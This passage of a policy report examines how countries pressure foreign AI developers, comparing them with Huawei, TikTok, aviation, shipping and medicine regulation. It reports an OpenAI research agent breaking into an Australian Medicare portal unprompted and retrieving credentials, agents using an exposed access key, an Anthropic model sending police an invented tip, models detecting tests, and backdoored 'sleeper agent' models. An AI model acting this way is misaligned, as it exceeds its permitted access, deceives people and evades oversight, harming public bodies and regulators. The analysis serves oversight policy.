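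The Grok cases came closer to a safety problem. In early January 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia the next day. Malaysia's regulator had already sent X two notices, and complained that the company was relying on users to report abuse. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit photographs for any user to put real people in revealing clothing. It would also stop generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Indonesia followed on 1 February on condition that X kept its promises.

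The editing limit applied worldwide, which makes this the strongest case here of a block changing a product everywhere. But Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks probably only added some urgency to a decision that X would have faced anyway. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January and California's attorney general opened one on 14 January, and the scandal was on front pages around the world. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened its own case later that month under its law on online platforms.

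The fix was also limited, since reporters who tested Grok in late January could still get it to make sexualised images of people who had not consented. Neither government had required an independent test before lifting its block. The EU has since banned AI systems that generate such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. The ban at least gives regulators a rule to enforce after press coverage fades.

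### What makes a local version cheap

The companies met most of these demands without retraining a model. They could instead change the ordinary software around it, much of which can treat users differently depending on where they are. A company can work out a user's country from their internet address, account or payment details, then show a notice, ask for a date of birth or switch off a feature. It can also run a filter, often a separate, smaller model, to block requests or answers that break a local rule.

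If ten engineers spent a year on such a system at $500,000 each, it would cost $5 million, far less than even the cheapest local version in the earlier example. Adding a second country would cost less because the system would already exist. But users can get round such a system, for instance by using software that makes them appear to be in another country.

Training a different model for one country is much more expensive. A rule that forbids certain training data could require a second training run, which would cost perhaps $1 billion in the earlier invented example. The developer must also repeat its safety tests, since results for one model may not hold for another. It then has to run both models and repeat much of this work for every new generation. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking, and the expense gives a developer a good reason to train one model that satisfies the strictest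 large market.

A cheaper middle option is to train a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, which changes how a model behaves without altering its original parameters. In *LoRA*, Hu and colleagues (2021) adapted the language model GPT-3 this way while training up to 10,000 times fewer parameters than ordinary retraining would. A developer could load one adapter for French users and another for Brazilian users. So even if a rule about how a model answers requires some training, a developer can comply in one country alone fairly cheaply. This is harder for a rule about what the model learned in the first place.

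Some demands are almost impossible to meet for only some customers. A developer that protects a model from theft for Europeans also protects it for the Americans and Indians who use the same model. An outside test of that model also covers everyone, and if the evaluators find a dangerous flaw, the developer would have trouble explaining why it fixed the flaw only for Europeans. This supports Iradukunda's position over Christoph's, at least for the Code's safety chapter.

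A developer can still release a model untested in one country before having it tested for sale in another. It could release the model in the United States in March, commission the outside test over the summer and launch in Europe in September. Europeans would get a tested model six months after Americans started using it untested. A developer could also keep its most capable model for internal use, so that no sale triggers the rule. To close the first gap, a government could refuse any model that the developer had released elsewhere before testing it. To close the second, it would have to make market access depend on how the company handles all its models, including those it doesn't sell.

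## Trust requirements for foreign suppliers

A government that makes market access depend on how a developer handles all its models has to be able to check. This is hard because the models run on computers the government doesn't own, often in another country, and the company decides what outsiders see. Britain had a similar problem with Chinese telecoms equipment, as did the United States with a Chinese social media app. Australia faced it in 2026, when an American AI agent broke into a government data portal.

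### What each method can reveal

Most ways of checking a supplier come from ordinary software, in which engineers write the instructions and a skilled reader can often work out what they do. An AI model is much less readable because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters that training sets automatically, and researchers can interpret only part of what those parameters do.

| Method | What a government gets | What it can miss |
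|---|---|---|
| Source-code inspection | Which data a service records, which filters it uses, whether test agents can reach the internet | What the model will do, which depends mostly on its parameters |
| Local data storage | Control over where the company keeps users' records | Remote access to those records, and anything about the model |
| Security-cleared staff | Access to secrets, such as unreleased models and attack reports | Whatever the company doesn't show them |
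| Outside auditors | Evidence that the company follows its own procedures | Bad procedures, and events that left no record |
| Change of ownership | A say in who gives the company orders | Flaws in the model, which stay the same under a new owner |
| Pre-release testing | Evidence of dangerous abilities and common failures | Rare failures, and models the company never releases |
| Duty to report incidents | Failures the company has noticed | Failures it hasn't noticed or doesn't consider serious |

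Code inspection can show, for example, whether an AI developer's agents can reach live websites during a test, but it can't rule out hidden behaviour in the model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, under common cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing will find.

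Accidental failures are easier to find, but only if they are fairly common. If evaluators give a model 3,000 tasks and see no serious failure, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about one task in 1,000. If customers give it 10 million tasks a day, that could still mean almost 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one in a million, evaluators would need about three million tasks with no serious failure. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both, but models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

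Evaluators also need to know that customers are using the model they tested. A developer can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The government then needs a way to check the fingerprint on the company's servers, and it has to repeat the check after every update.

Storing data locally protects users less than it seems to, because engineers abroad may still be able to open it. American law can also require an American company to hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. Governments often have to take a company's word for where its data is. During an inquiry, TikTok told Ireland's data protection regulator that it did not store Europeans' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had found some there. The regulator fined it €530 million the next month, mainly because staff in China could open Europeans'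 data remotely.

### Huawei's evaluation centre

BT, Britain's largest telecoms company, chose the Chinese company Huawei as a major equipment supplier in 2005. To reassure the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre near Oxford in 2010. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, but the staff held British security clearances and could read the source code of the products it sold to British networks. After members of parliament complained that Huawei was in effect inspecting itself, the government created an oversight board in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, whose members came from government, the phone companies and Huawei.

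In its annual reports from 2015 to 2017, the board told the government that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. In 2018 it gave only limited assurance, because the centre had found shortcomings in how Huawei built its software. In 2019 it reported that Huawei had made no material progress on those problems and that the centre had found significant new ones.

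The most basic problem was that, nearly a decade after it opened, the centre still could not confirm that the code it read was the code running in British networks. Engineers compile source code into a working program, and compiling the same code twice in the same way should produce the same program. Huawei's process was too inconsistent for the centre to check this for most products. If a government can't check an AI model's fingerprint, it likewise can't confirm that the model it tested is the one in use.

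Huawei fixed some of the problems the centre found. In the software for one 4G base station, the centre found 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, which made it very hard to be sure that Huawei had updated them all. A later release had only six full copies, but it still contained publicly known flaws, some more than ten years old. In 2019 the centre found such a serious flaw in Huawei's broadband equipment that phone companies had to take exceptional steps to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaw but introduced another major problem in the process.

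Huawei also promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving how the whole company wrote software, even though Britain provided a small share of its revenue. Britain may have had more influence than the size of its market would suggest because Huawei's customers elsewhere could read the board's published findings. But the board saw no detailed plan in 2019 and noted only limited progress in 2020.

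Britain's official reason for excluding Huawei from its 5G networks was the effect of American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply, not the bad code. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, didn't think the defects came from Chinese state interference. The government already knew about the defects in January 2020, when it decided to let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of the 5G network. In May the United States stopped Huawei from getting chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar chips, and that they could no longer manage the risk. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and told phone companies to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027.

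American diplomats and many Conservative members of parliament had been pressing for a ban all year, so the chips may have mattered less than the government suggested. Either way, Huawei could hardly have prevented its exclusion with better software. A developer that opens its models to foreign inspectors takes a similar risk, because the inspectors' government can still exclude it for reasons unrelated to what they find.

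### TikTok's restructuring

American officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they watched. In response, TikTok began a plan called Project Texas, setting up a separate American subsidiary to handle data on users in the United States and storing the data with Oracle, an American cloud company. Under a draft agreement from August 2022, American officials would approve the subsidiary's board, Oracle would inspect the source code and build the app from it, and the government could shut TikTok down for certain violations. TikTok said it spent more than $2 billion on the plan.

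That proposal combined nearly every method in the table above, and the government still refused it. The Justice Department told a federal court that Oracle would need about three years to review the two billion lines of source code. By then TikTok would have rewritten much of it. Officials also thought they lacked the staff and the visibility to catch violations. They had reason to doubt ByteDance's word, because the company had admitted in December 2022 that employees used TikTok data to track journalists while looking for the source of leaks.

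Congress then replaced the demand for inspection with a demand for new ownership. A law passed in April 2024 required TikTok to cut its ties with ByteDance or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump delayed enforcing it for a year while his officials negotiated, and in January 2026 a joint venture with mostly American and allied investors took over the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Emirati fund, each hold 15 per cent. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent, just below the law's limit of 20 per cent.

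The joint venture licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American users' data, so the new owner still depends on software that ByteDance wrote. Although the United States had about 170 million TikTok users and a ban already in law, it secured a change only to the American version of the app. ByteDance still owns TikTok in Britain, Brazil and Japan.

Few other countries could force a sale like this. If Australia made OpenAI sell its Australian business, the new owner would still buy its models from OpenAI, which would train and test them in the United States as before.

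### The breach and the late email

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model a research question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, an Australian state. The model, which was for internal use only and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, had trouble finding the answer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government later tabled in parliament, reports that the model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the article, early on 19 June, Australian time, the model found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

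Neither OpenAI nor the government has found evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. The direct harm was small, but the event was alarming because nobody had told the agent to break in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI's security team looked back through billions of agent runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there saw the email a day and a half later. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent, and 92 days after the breach.

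A legal deadline would mainly have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI recording the incident and Services Australia hearing about it. Under the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice, counted from the day OpenAI recorded the incident, Services Australia would have heard by 17 August instead of 10 September. The 54 days were a delay in detecting the breach, which a duty to report would not have shortened unless the law also required the company to monitor its agents.

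Pre-release testing would probably not have caught this either. The company never meant to release the model, so a rule tied to release wouldn't have applied. The behaviour may also have been very rare. If OpenAI's agents had caused twenty serious breaches in a billion runs, an outside evaluator who watched 10,000 runs would have had about a one in 5,000 chance of seeing one. The company's own monitoring can cover every run, so access to a developer's logs could be more useful to a government than a few weeks of testing the finished model.

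The first email also turned out to be incomplete. OpenAI wrote in it that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords or keys). Less than three weeks later, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduced a company statement that included credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but the government could check the earlier account only by investigating its own server.

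The statement covered three other public bodies. OpenAI's agents had retrieved technical information from a crime statistics agency in New South Wales, used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, and collected statistics from the Institute of Health and Welfare. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI didn't think the last case was serious enough to disclose under its own criteria, because the access seemed consistent with public use. That may be a fair judgement, but it shows why a reporting law needs its own definition of an incident.

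### OpenAI's evidence to Parliament

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 23 September. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Albanese described it in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Five days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force to respond to incidents.

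On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). The company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would add monitoring during the training of new models. He also said OpenAI would support tighter regulation, including mandatory reporting of breaches.

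OpenAI had already described more important changes in its September post. It had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so agents there now use stored copies of web pages. It had also tightened other network restrictions and expanded its monitoring, which it says would now detect activity like the Medicare breach and alert staff urgently. These changes affect how the company develops and tests models everywhere and directly address what went wrong, but no outsider appears to have checked them.

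Anthropic also gave evidence to the committee. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models. He said Anthropic would have reported a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Three days later the company disclosed that, during a test, one of its models had sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder. The police complained that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Orr may have meant within days of detecting a breach, which would be a much weaker promise.

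He couldn't say whether Anthropic's customers had used its models against Australian government systems. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relies on the Guardian's coverage, says that he cited the company's "zero data retention" policy, under which it doesn't keep some customers' data. Customers want this for privacy, and many governments would insist on it for their own departments, but an auditor who arrives after an incident may find nothing to examine.

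### What Australia has decided

The government commissioned a rapid review, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November, accepting all of them. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate, but found the company constructive afterwards. It also criticised the government, because its procedures were suited to attacks by malicious people and officials didn't consider the incident's wider implications early, as they were unsure whether it was new.

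The first recommendation is to exchange more information with frontier developers, for example by working with OpenAI's Australian task force and seconding staff to the companies. The third is for the government to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents and misbehaving models. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) summarises others, which cover staff training, stronger cyber defences and making fewer government systems reachable from the internet. Another recommendation is for officials to work out what capacity the AI Safety Institute needs to evaluate models.

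The second recommendation bears most directly on bargaining power. It advises the government to keep encouraging frontier developers to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, "in order to maximise leverage". A local laboratory would give a regulator staff to question and assets to seize. It would raise L, what the developer loses by leaving, but also W, what the country loses by carrying out its threat, because jobs would go if the developer left. The investment would therefore increase the government's leverage only if officials were still willing to enforce the rules against the developer.

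Albanese announced a new regulator and duties for frontier developers on the same day. Besides the independent evaluations, security controls and incident reports already described, White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework. The AI Safety Institute would assess the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people able to do this would come from. Nobody has answered publicly yet, and Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that even a well-staffed centre can take years to learn whether it is examining the right thing.

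None of the new duties was binding as of early December 2026. The government had only agreed to consider a reporting rule. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the government had set no date for introducing the legislation, though it has said it expects to legislate in 2027. Australia has general hacking laws, but it is unclear whether they cover a company whose model breaks into a system without instructions. Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it hadn't broken the law. The review suggested closing this gap with a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm.

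The new law would cover a similar case only if its security duty extends to models that a company uses internally, including in tests in California.

### Why OpenAI changed its practice

OpenAI changed how it tests models after Australia and other countries complained, but this is doubtful evidence that deployer states can influence frontier developers. The Hugging Face break-in had already come to light in July, and Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI attributed its tighter network restrictions and monitoring to that incident. The break-in also prompted the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

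American politicians were already involved by then. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that House Democrats wrote to the company in August, a month before Australia knew it had a complaint. On 10 September, *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reported a Senate investigation. OpenAI had emailed Services Australia the day before, American time, so the report can't have prompted the email, though the investigation might have.

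OpenAI also had its own reasons to act. A company that can't confine its agents risks lawsuits and loses customers. OpenAI also had commercial plans in Australia. Mediaweek's *OpenAI expands to Sydney despite company’s ‘code red’ call* says the country was among its top ten markets for paid subscribers, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI launches nationwide AI initiative in Australia* describes a partnership to build a large AI data centre in Sydney. These interests may be what made Australian pressure effective, but they would have given OpenAI a reason to repair its reputation in Australia even if the government had demanded nothing.

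Australian pressure best explains the apology, Kwon's trip, the local task force and the money for cyber defences, all of which are specific to Australia. After Albanese's complaint, Kwon also promised to notify affected parties at once, and this promise seems to apply to every country. It is probably the best evidence that Australia changed OpenAI's practice worldwide, although OpenAI's slow response to the Hugging Face breach had already drawn attention to the same failing.

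Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business* quotes consultant Des Viranna, who says OpenAI's commitments came "only when a parliament asked for them". That is wrong about the blocked internet access, which OpenAI described as already in place a week before the hearing. It is more accurate about the wider reporting promises, though some of those also came before Kwon spoke.

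Knowing when OpenAI's engineers cut off live internet access would help most in establishing whether Australia influenced the decision. If they did it before 10 September, Australia played no part, because nobody in its government knew about the breach then. Albanese's speech is a plausible cause if they did it in the last week of September. The date must be in the company's records, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could obtain it.

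Comparing Australia with the United States would also help, because OpenAI's agents tried and failed to break into the US Department of Education's website over the same summer. If OpenAI, after finding each incident, told that department much sooner than it told Services Australia, the company was probably paying attention to who could hurt it. If it was equally slow with both and is now equally fast with everyone, wider publicity or its own interest explains the change better than anything Australia did. If the monitoring shrinks once journalists lose interest, publicity was probably the main reason for it. Bot Mutiny puts the cost of reviewing the agents' activity at more than $500,000 a day, so OpenAI will have a reason to cut back.

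### When the worry is the home state

Australia complained about a careless test and a late email, and inspection can help with both. Inspection helps much less when a government distrusts the state that the supplier has to obey. Britain's cyber security agency pointed out in January 2020 that Chinese law could compel Huawei to act against British interests. The evaluation centre could examine what Huawei had written, but it could not tell what the Chinese government might order later. American officials made much the same argument about ByteDance, and the courts accepted it.

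Deployer states have a similar worry about the United States. In June 2026, American export restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models for all its customers. A foreign inspector could not have found this risk in the company's code. Even a developer that is entirely honest with Australia's evaluators might have to cut off Australian users the next day.

A government can respond by limiting what an order from the supplier's home state could do. It can have the model run on servers in its own country, hold the encryption keys itself, and keep a second supplier ready. An open-weight model offers more protection, because once a hospital has downloaded a copy, no foreign government can withdraw it, alter it or use it to read patients' records remotely. The remaining danger is anything harmful the developer trained into the model before release. *Sleeper Agents* suggests that inspectors may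 not find it, but the copy they examine will at least stay the same.

A frontier developer is unlikely to hand over a copy of its best model on these terms, since anyone who stole the copy could run it. Developers therefore have most reason to refuse the methods that protect best against the home state. Australia hasn't asked for these methods, and its planned duties instead cover how companies test, secure and report on their models. Those duties would help with another Medicare breach but not with another export order.

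## Lessons from aircraft, ships, medicines and nuclear fuel

Governments set safety conditions on foreign suppliers and buyers long before frontier AI models existed. They have closed their airspace to foreign airlines, held foreign ships in port, turned back foreign medicines and refused to sell uranium. Some of these policies are decades old, so their effects are easier to judge than those of any AI rule.

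### Rating other countries' aviation regulators

Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a country can check the documents and physical condition of a foreign plane when it lands, but has no right to inspect the airline in the airline's home country. *International Travel*, an archived page from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains that the agency assesses the airline's national regulator instead.

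The FAA began these assessments in 1992. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, they cover eight areas, including a country's aviation laws, the training of its technical staff and how officials deal with safety problems. The standards come from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, so the FAA holds countries to rules they have already accepted. The FAA rates a country Category 1 if it meets the standards and Category 2 if it doesn't.

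A Category 2 rating lets a country's airlines keep their routes to the United States but not add any, as the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* explained when the United States downgraded Mexico in 2021. American airlines also had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own names. Mexico regained Category 1 in 2023, but the Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026) reports that it now has until December to fix 21 problems. To keep the rating, the government will raise its regulator's budget and hire 100 operational staff, according to Na’a's *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU* (2026).

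The United States can therefore affect how another government supervises its airlines, even on routes that never touch American airspace. The results look impressive. Two-thirds of the regulators in the early assessments had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90 per cent of rated countries were in Category 1 (Federal Register, 2022). The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), which lists ratings from April of that year, has only four of its 84 entries in Category 2: Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of Eastern Caribbean states.

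These figures make the programme look more successful than it is, though. The FAA rates a new country only after one of its airlines applies to serve the United States or share flights with an American airline. The FAA also removes countries that have had no such flights and little contact with the agency for two years. A country that fails and gives up is therefore eventually dropped from the list, which raises the share of listed countries that pass.

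A downgrade can be effective without costing a country much. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, simulated the effects of Malaysia's 2019 downgrade and estimated a loss of 722.5 million ringgit, or about 0.05 per cent of the economy. They also cite research on the Philippines finding that the American downgrade did little harm to its aviation sector, while the EU ban that followed caused a lasting fall in tourism. Hiring a hundred inspectors costs far less than such losses, so even a modest penalty can make hiring them worthwhile.

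### The EU's list of banned airlines

European countries used to decide individually which airlines to ban as unsafe. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) describes an airline that some member states banned in 2005 while others still let it land. The airline moved its flights to the nearest airports across the border and bused its passengers there. Airlines from the countries that had imposed the ban also faced retaliation.

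After several fatal accidents in the summer of 2005, the EU agreed on a common list of banned airlines. Since 2006, airlines on the list have been barred from all EU airspace. The European Commission proposes changes to the list, and a committee of national representatives votes on them. The committee approved every proposal unanimously in its first 12 years. If a country's regulator oversees safety poorly, the EU can ban every airline that the regulator supervises. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* reports 154 banned airlines in June 2026.

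Much of the evidence comes from inspectors who check planes at the airport against a 53-item list covering pilots' licences, safety equipment, cargo and the condition of the aircraft. They may not have time to check every item before the plane leaves. The Commission also uses ICAO's audits and, since 2014, the safety reviews that foreign airlines must pass before they can fly to the EU.

The average score for faults found in airport inspections fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.65 in early 2018, a drop of about 60 per cent. Some of this improvement is automatic, because a ban removes the worst airlines from the sample. The Commission was also evaluating its own policy. Its better evidence comes from Kazakhstan, where officials said the ban had made air safety a political priority for several years and led to an ambitious reform. The EU eventually lifted the ban. Kazakhstan now hopes for flights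 to the United States as well. *FAA Completes Safety Audit of Kazakhstan Aviation System* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that American inspectors recently spent five days there.

Kyrgyzstan took much longer. Its airlines were on the first list in 2006 and stayed there until June 2026. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reports that the Kyrgyz regulator, in its effort to end the ban, had recently suspended the licences of five airlines, leaving seven. Some officials and airlines from listed countries told the Commission that a ban can make reform harder, because an airline that loses routes and pays more for insurance has less money for safety. The EU partly answers this objection by paying for technical help.

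The list probably also has effects beyond the bans themselves. Only a small share of the Commission's investigations have ended in a ban, often because the airline or its regulator fixed the problem first. Owners have tried to avoid bans by moving an airline's planes, managers and staff to a new airline in another country, but the Commission has investigated those airlines too.

### The 737 MAX

The ratings and the EU list mostly put pressure on countries with weaker regulators. The Boeing 737 MAX is a better test of whether other countries can act before the home state does, since Boeing is American and the FAA had certified the plane. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people altogether. In both crashes, flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

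China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, while American officials still saw "no basis" for doing so, according to Channels TV's *Key dates in the Boeing 737 MAX crisis* (2019). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency followed on 12 March, when the United States and Canada were the main countries still allowing it to fly, according to Axios' *Everything you need to know about the Boeing 737 MAX crashes* (2019). The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the plane on 13 March, saying that new evidence from the wreckage suggested the two crashes might have a common cause. The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) notes that President Trump had also called for the order. Foreign pressure may have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the new evidence because so much happened in those two days.

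The plane's return to service is clearer evidence of European influence. EASA insisted on its own review of the design, which took around 20 experts about 20 months (EASA, 2020), and did its own flight tests. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020, and EASA waited until the end of January 2021. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that Boeing also promised further improvements at EASA's insistence, including another source of data to check against the sensors involved in the crashes. In December 2022, the US Congress required this additional data source for the whole 737 MAX fleet, so a European demand changed the plane everywhere.

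EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that a 2011 agreement with the United States had gradually reduced Europe's role in reviewing planes approved by the FAA. He said Europe would now be more independent. Relying on the home state's regulator had saved Europe work for years, but it meant few people outside the United States had examined the 737 MAX closely before the crashes.

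### Inspecting ships in port

A shipowner can register a ship in almost any country. That country, called the flag state, is then responsible for the ship's safety. Owners have often chosen Panama or Liberia, where taxes are low and supervision was once weak. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany and spilled more than 220,000 tonnes of oil. Four years later, 14 European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum, an agreement to inspect foreign ships in their ports.

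The inspectors apply international conventions on safety, pollution and working conditions, even to ships registered in countries that haven't ratified them. If they find a serious fault, they detain the ship until the owner fixes it, and the owner pays for the delay. A ship that is detained repeatedly can be banned from every port in the region, which now includes most of coastal Europe and Canada. In recent years they have carried out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detained about 4 per cent of the ships. They inspect the riskiest ships every five or six months and the safest only every two or three years, so a good record saves an owner time.

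*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) studied Swedish inspections and found that a ship had about 63 per cent fewer faults at its next inspection. This figure could be too high, because some of the worst ships may never have come back for another inspection. Even so, the effect is large for a check that usually takes less than a day.

Flag states improved too. The authorities publish each flag's detention record, and they inspect every ship more often if its flag has a bad one. Elizabeth DeSombre argues in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that several popular flag states raised their standards because they were being shut out of benefits like easy port access. Flag states earn fees from shipowners, who can move their ships to another register if a flag causes them trouble, so European ports could influence Panama even though they had no power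 over its government.

This influence weakens when shipowners can trade elsewhere. Since 2022, several hundred ageing tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers such as India and China, often with doubtful insurance and sometimes under false flags. Most of these tankers do not need to stop at a European port.

### Double hulls

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 37,000 tonnes of oil. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The act required new tankers calling at American ports to have a double hull, with a space between the outer hull and the oil. It also set deadlines for older tankers to leave the trade, mostly by 2010. The US Coast Guard could turn away a ship that didn't comply.

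The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a double-hull rule in March 1992, about a year and a half after the American law. The IMO rule was slightly more flexible because it also accepted some other designs. The EU used the same tactic after the tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. It banned single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from its ports in October 2003, and the IMO sped up its worldwide phase-out that December.

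The double-hull rule changed tankers everywhere. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, estimated from American accident data that a double hull cut the average size of a tanker spill by 62 per cent.

The United States was the world's largest oil importer, so shipowners had a strong reason to comply, and they couldn't change a tanker's hull for each voyage. Owners could have kept a separate fleet for America, and some did send older tankers to other routes. But a new tanker lasts 25 years or more, and an owner who ordered one with a single hull would have given up the American market for all that time. In 1990 Royal Dutch Shell said it would stop sending its own tankers to most American ports because it feared unlimited liability for spills. The threat had little effect because other companies carried the oil.

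### Medicines and the evidence behind them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no authority over a clinic in Poland, but it decides what evidence to accept when a company wants to sell a drug to Americans. Under a rule from 2008, it accepts a foreign trial that it did not authorise in advance only if the trial followed good clinical practice, which includes review by an independent ethics committee, patients' informed consent and reliable records. The FDA must also be able to check the data through an inspection if necessary.

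An AI regulator could use a similar rule to influence tests outside its territory. It could refuse to accept a safety test as evidence unless the developer had confined its agents properly, kept complete logs and allowed outsiders to examine them. It wouldn't need to claim authority over a laboratory in California to do this. The EU might find this approach easier than arguing about whether its AI Act covers a model that escapes a test. But the rule wouldn't apply to models kept for internal use, just as a drug company doesn't have to send the FDA trials of a drug it never tries to sell in America.

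The FDA rarely inspects foreign clinical trials in person. In *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), the US health department's inspector general found that 80 per cent of the drug applications approved in 2008 contained foreign data. The FDA had inspected only 0.7 per cent of the foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9 per cent of those in the United States. Companies still have reason to follow the rules, because a drug can earn billions of dollars and rejected evidence could delay it for years. European and Japanese regulators use much the same standard, so one properly run trial can support applications in all three markets.

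For factories, the FDA relies on inspections and import bans. Foreign manufacturers can refuse to let its inspectors in, but the FDA can then stop their products at the border. The United States has used a similar threat to get access to the audits of Chinese companies listed on its stock exchanges.

In 2008 the FDA banned more than 30 drugs made at two factories owned by Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company. Ranbaxy had made false statements about its testing. In 2012 it agreed to hire outside experts, withdraw applications that contained false data and set up a separate office to check its data. The next year its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the company paid $500 million. The 2012 agreement changed how the company worked, which is the kind of change governments want from AI developers. But in January 2014 FDA inspectors found that staff at another Ranbaxy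 factory had repeated failed tests until they got a passing result.

Inspections have been too rare to prevent such problems. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, estimated in 2008 that the FDA would need more than 13 years to inspect every foreign drug factory once. In 2016 it reported that the FDA might never have inspected about a third of them. Foreign factories have also often had weeks of notice before inspections, while American ones usually get none. *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?* (Noh, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compared generic drugs made in India with matched equivalents made in the United States. Severe adverse events were 54 per cent more common among patients taking the Indian versions, mostly because of older drugs.

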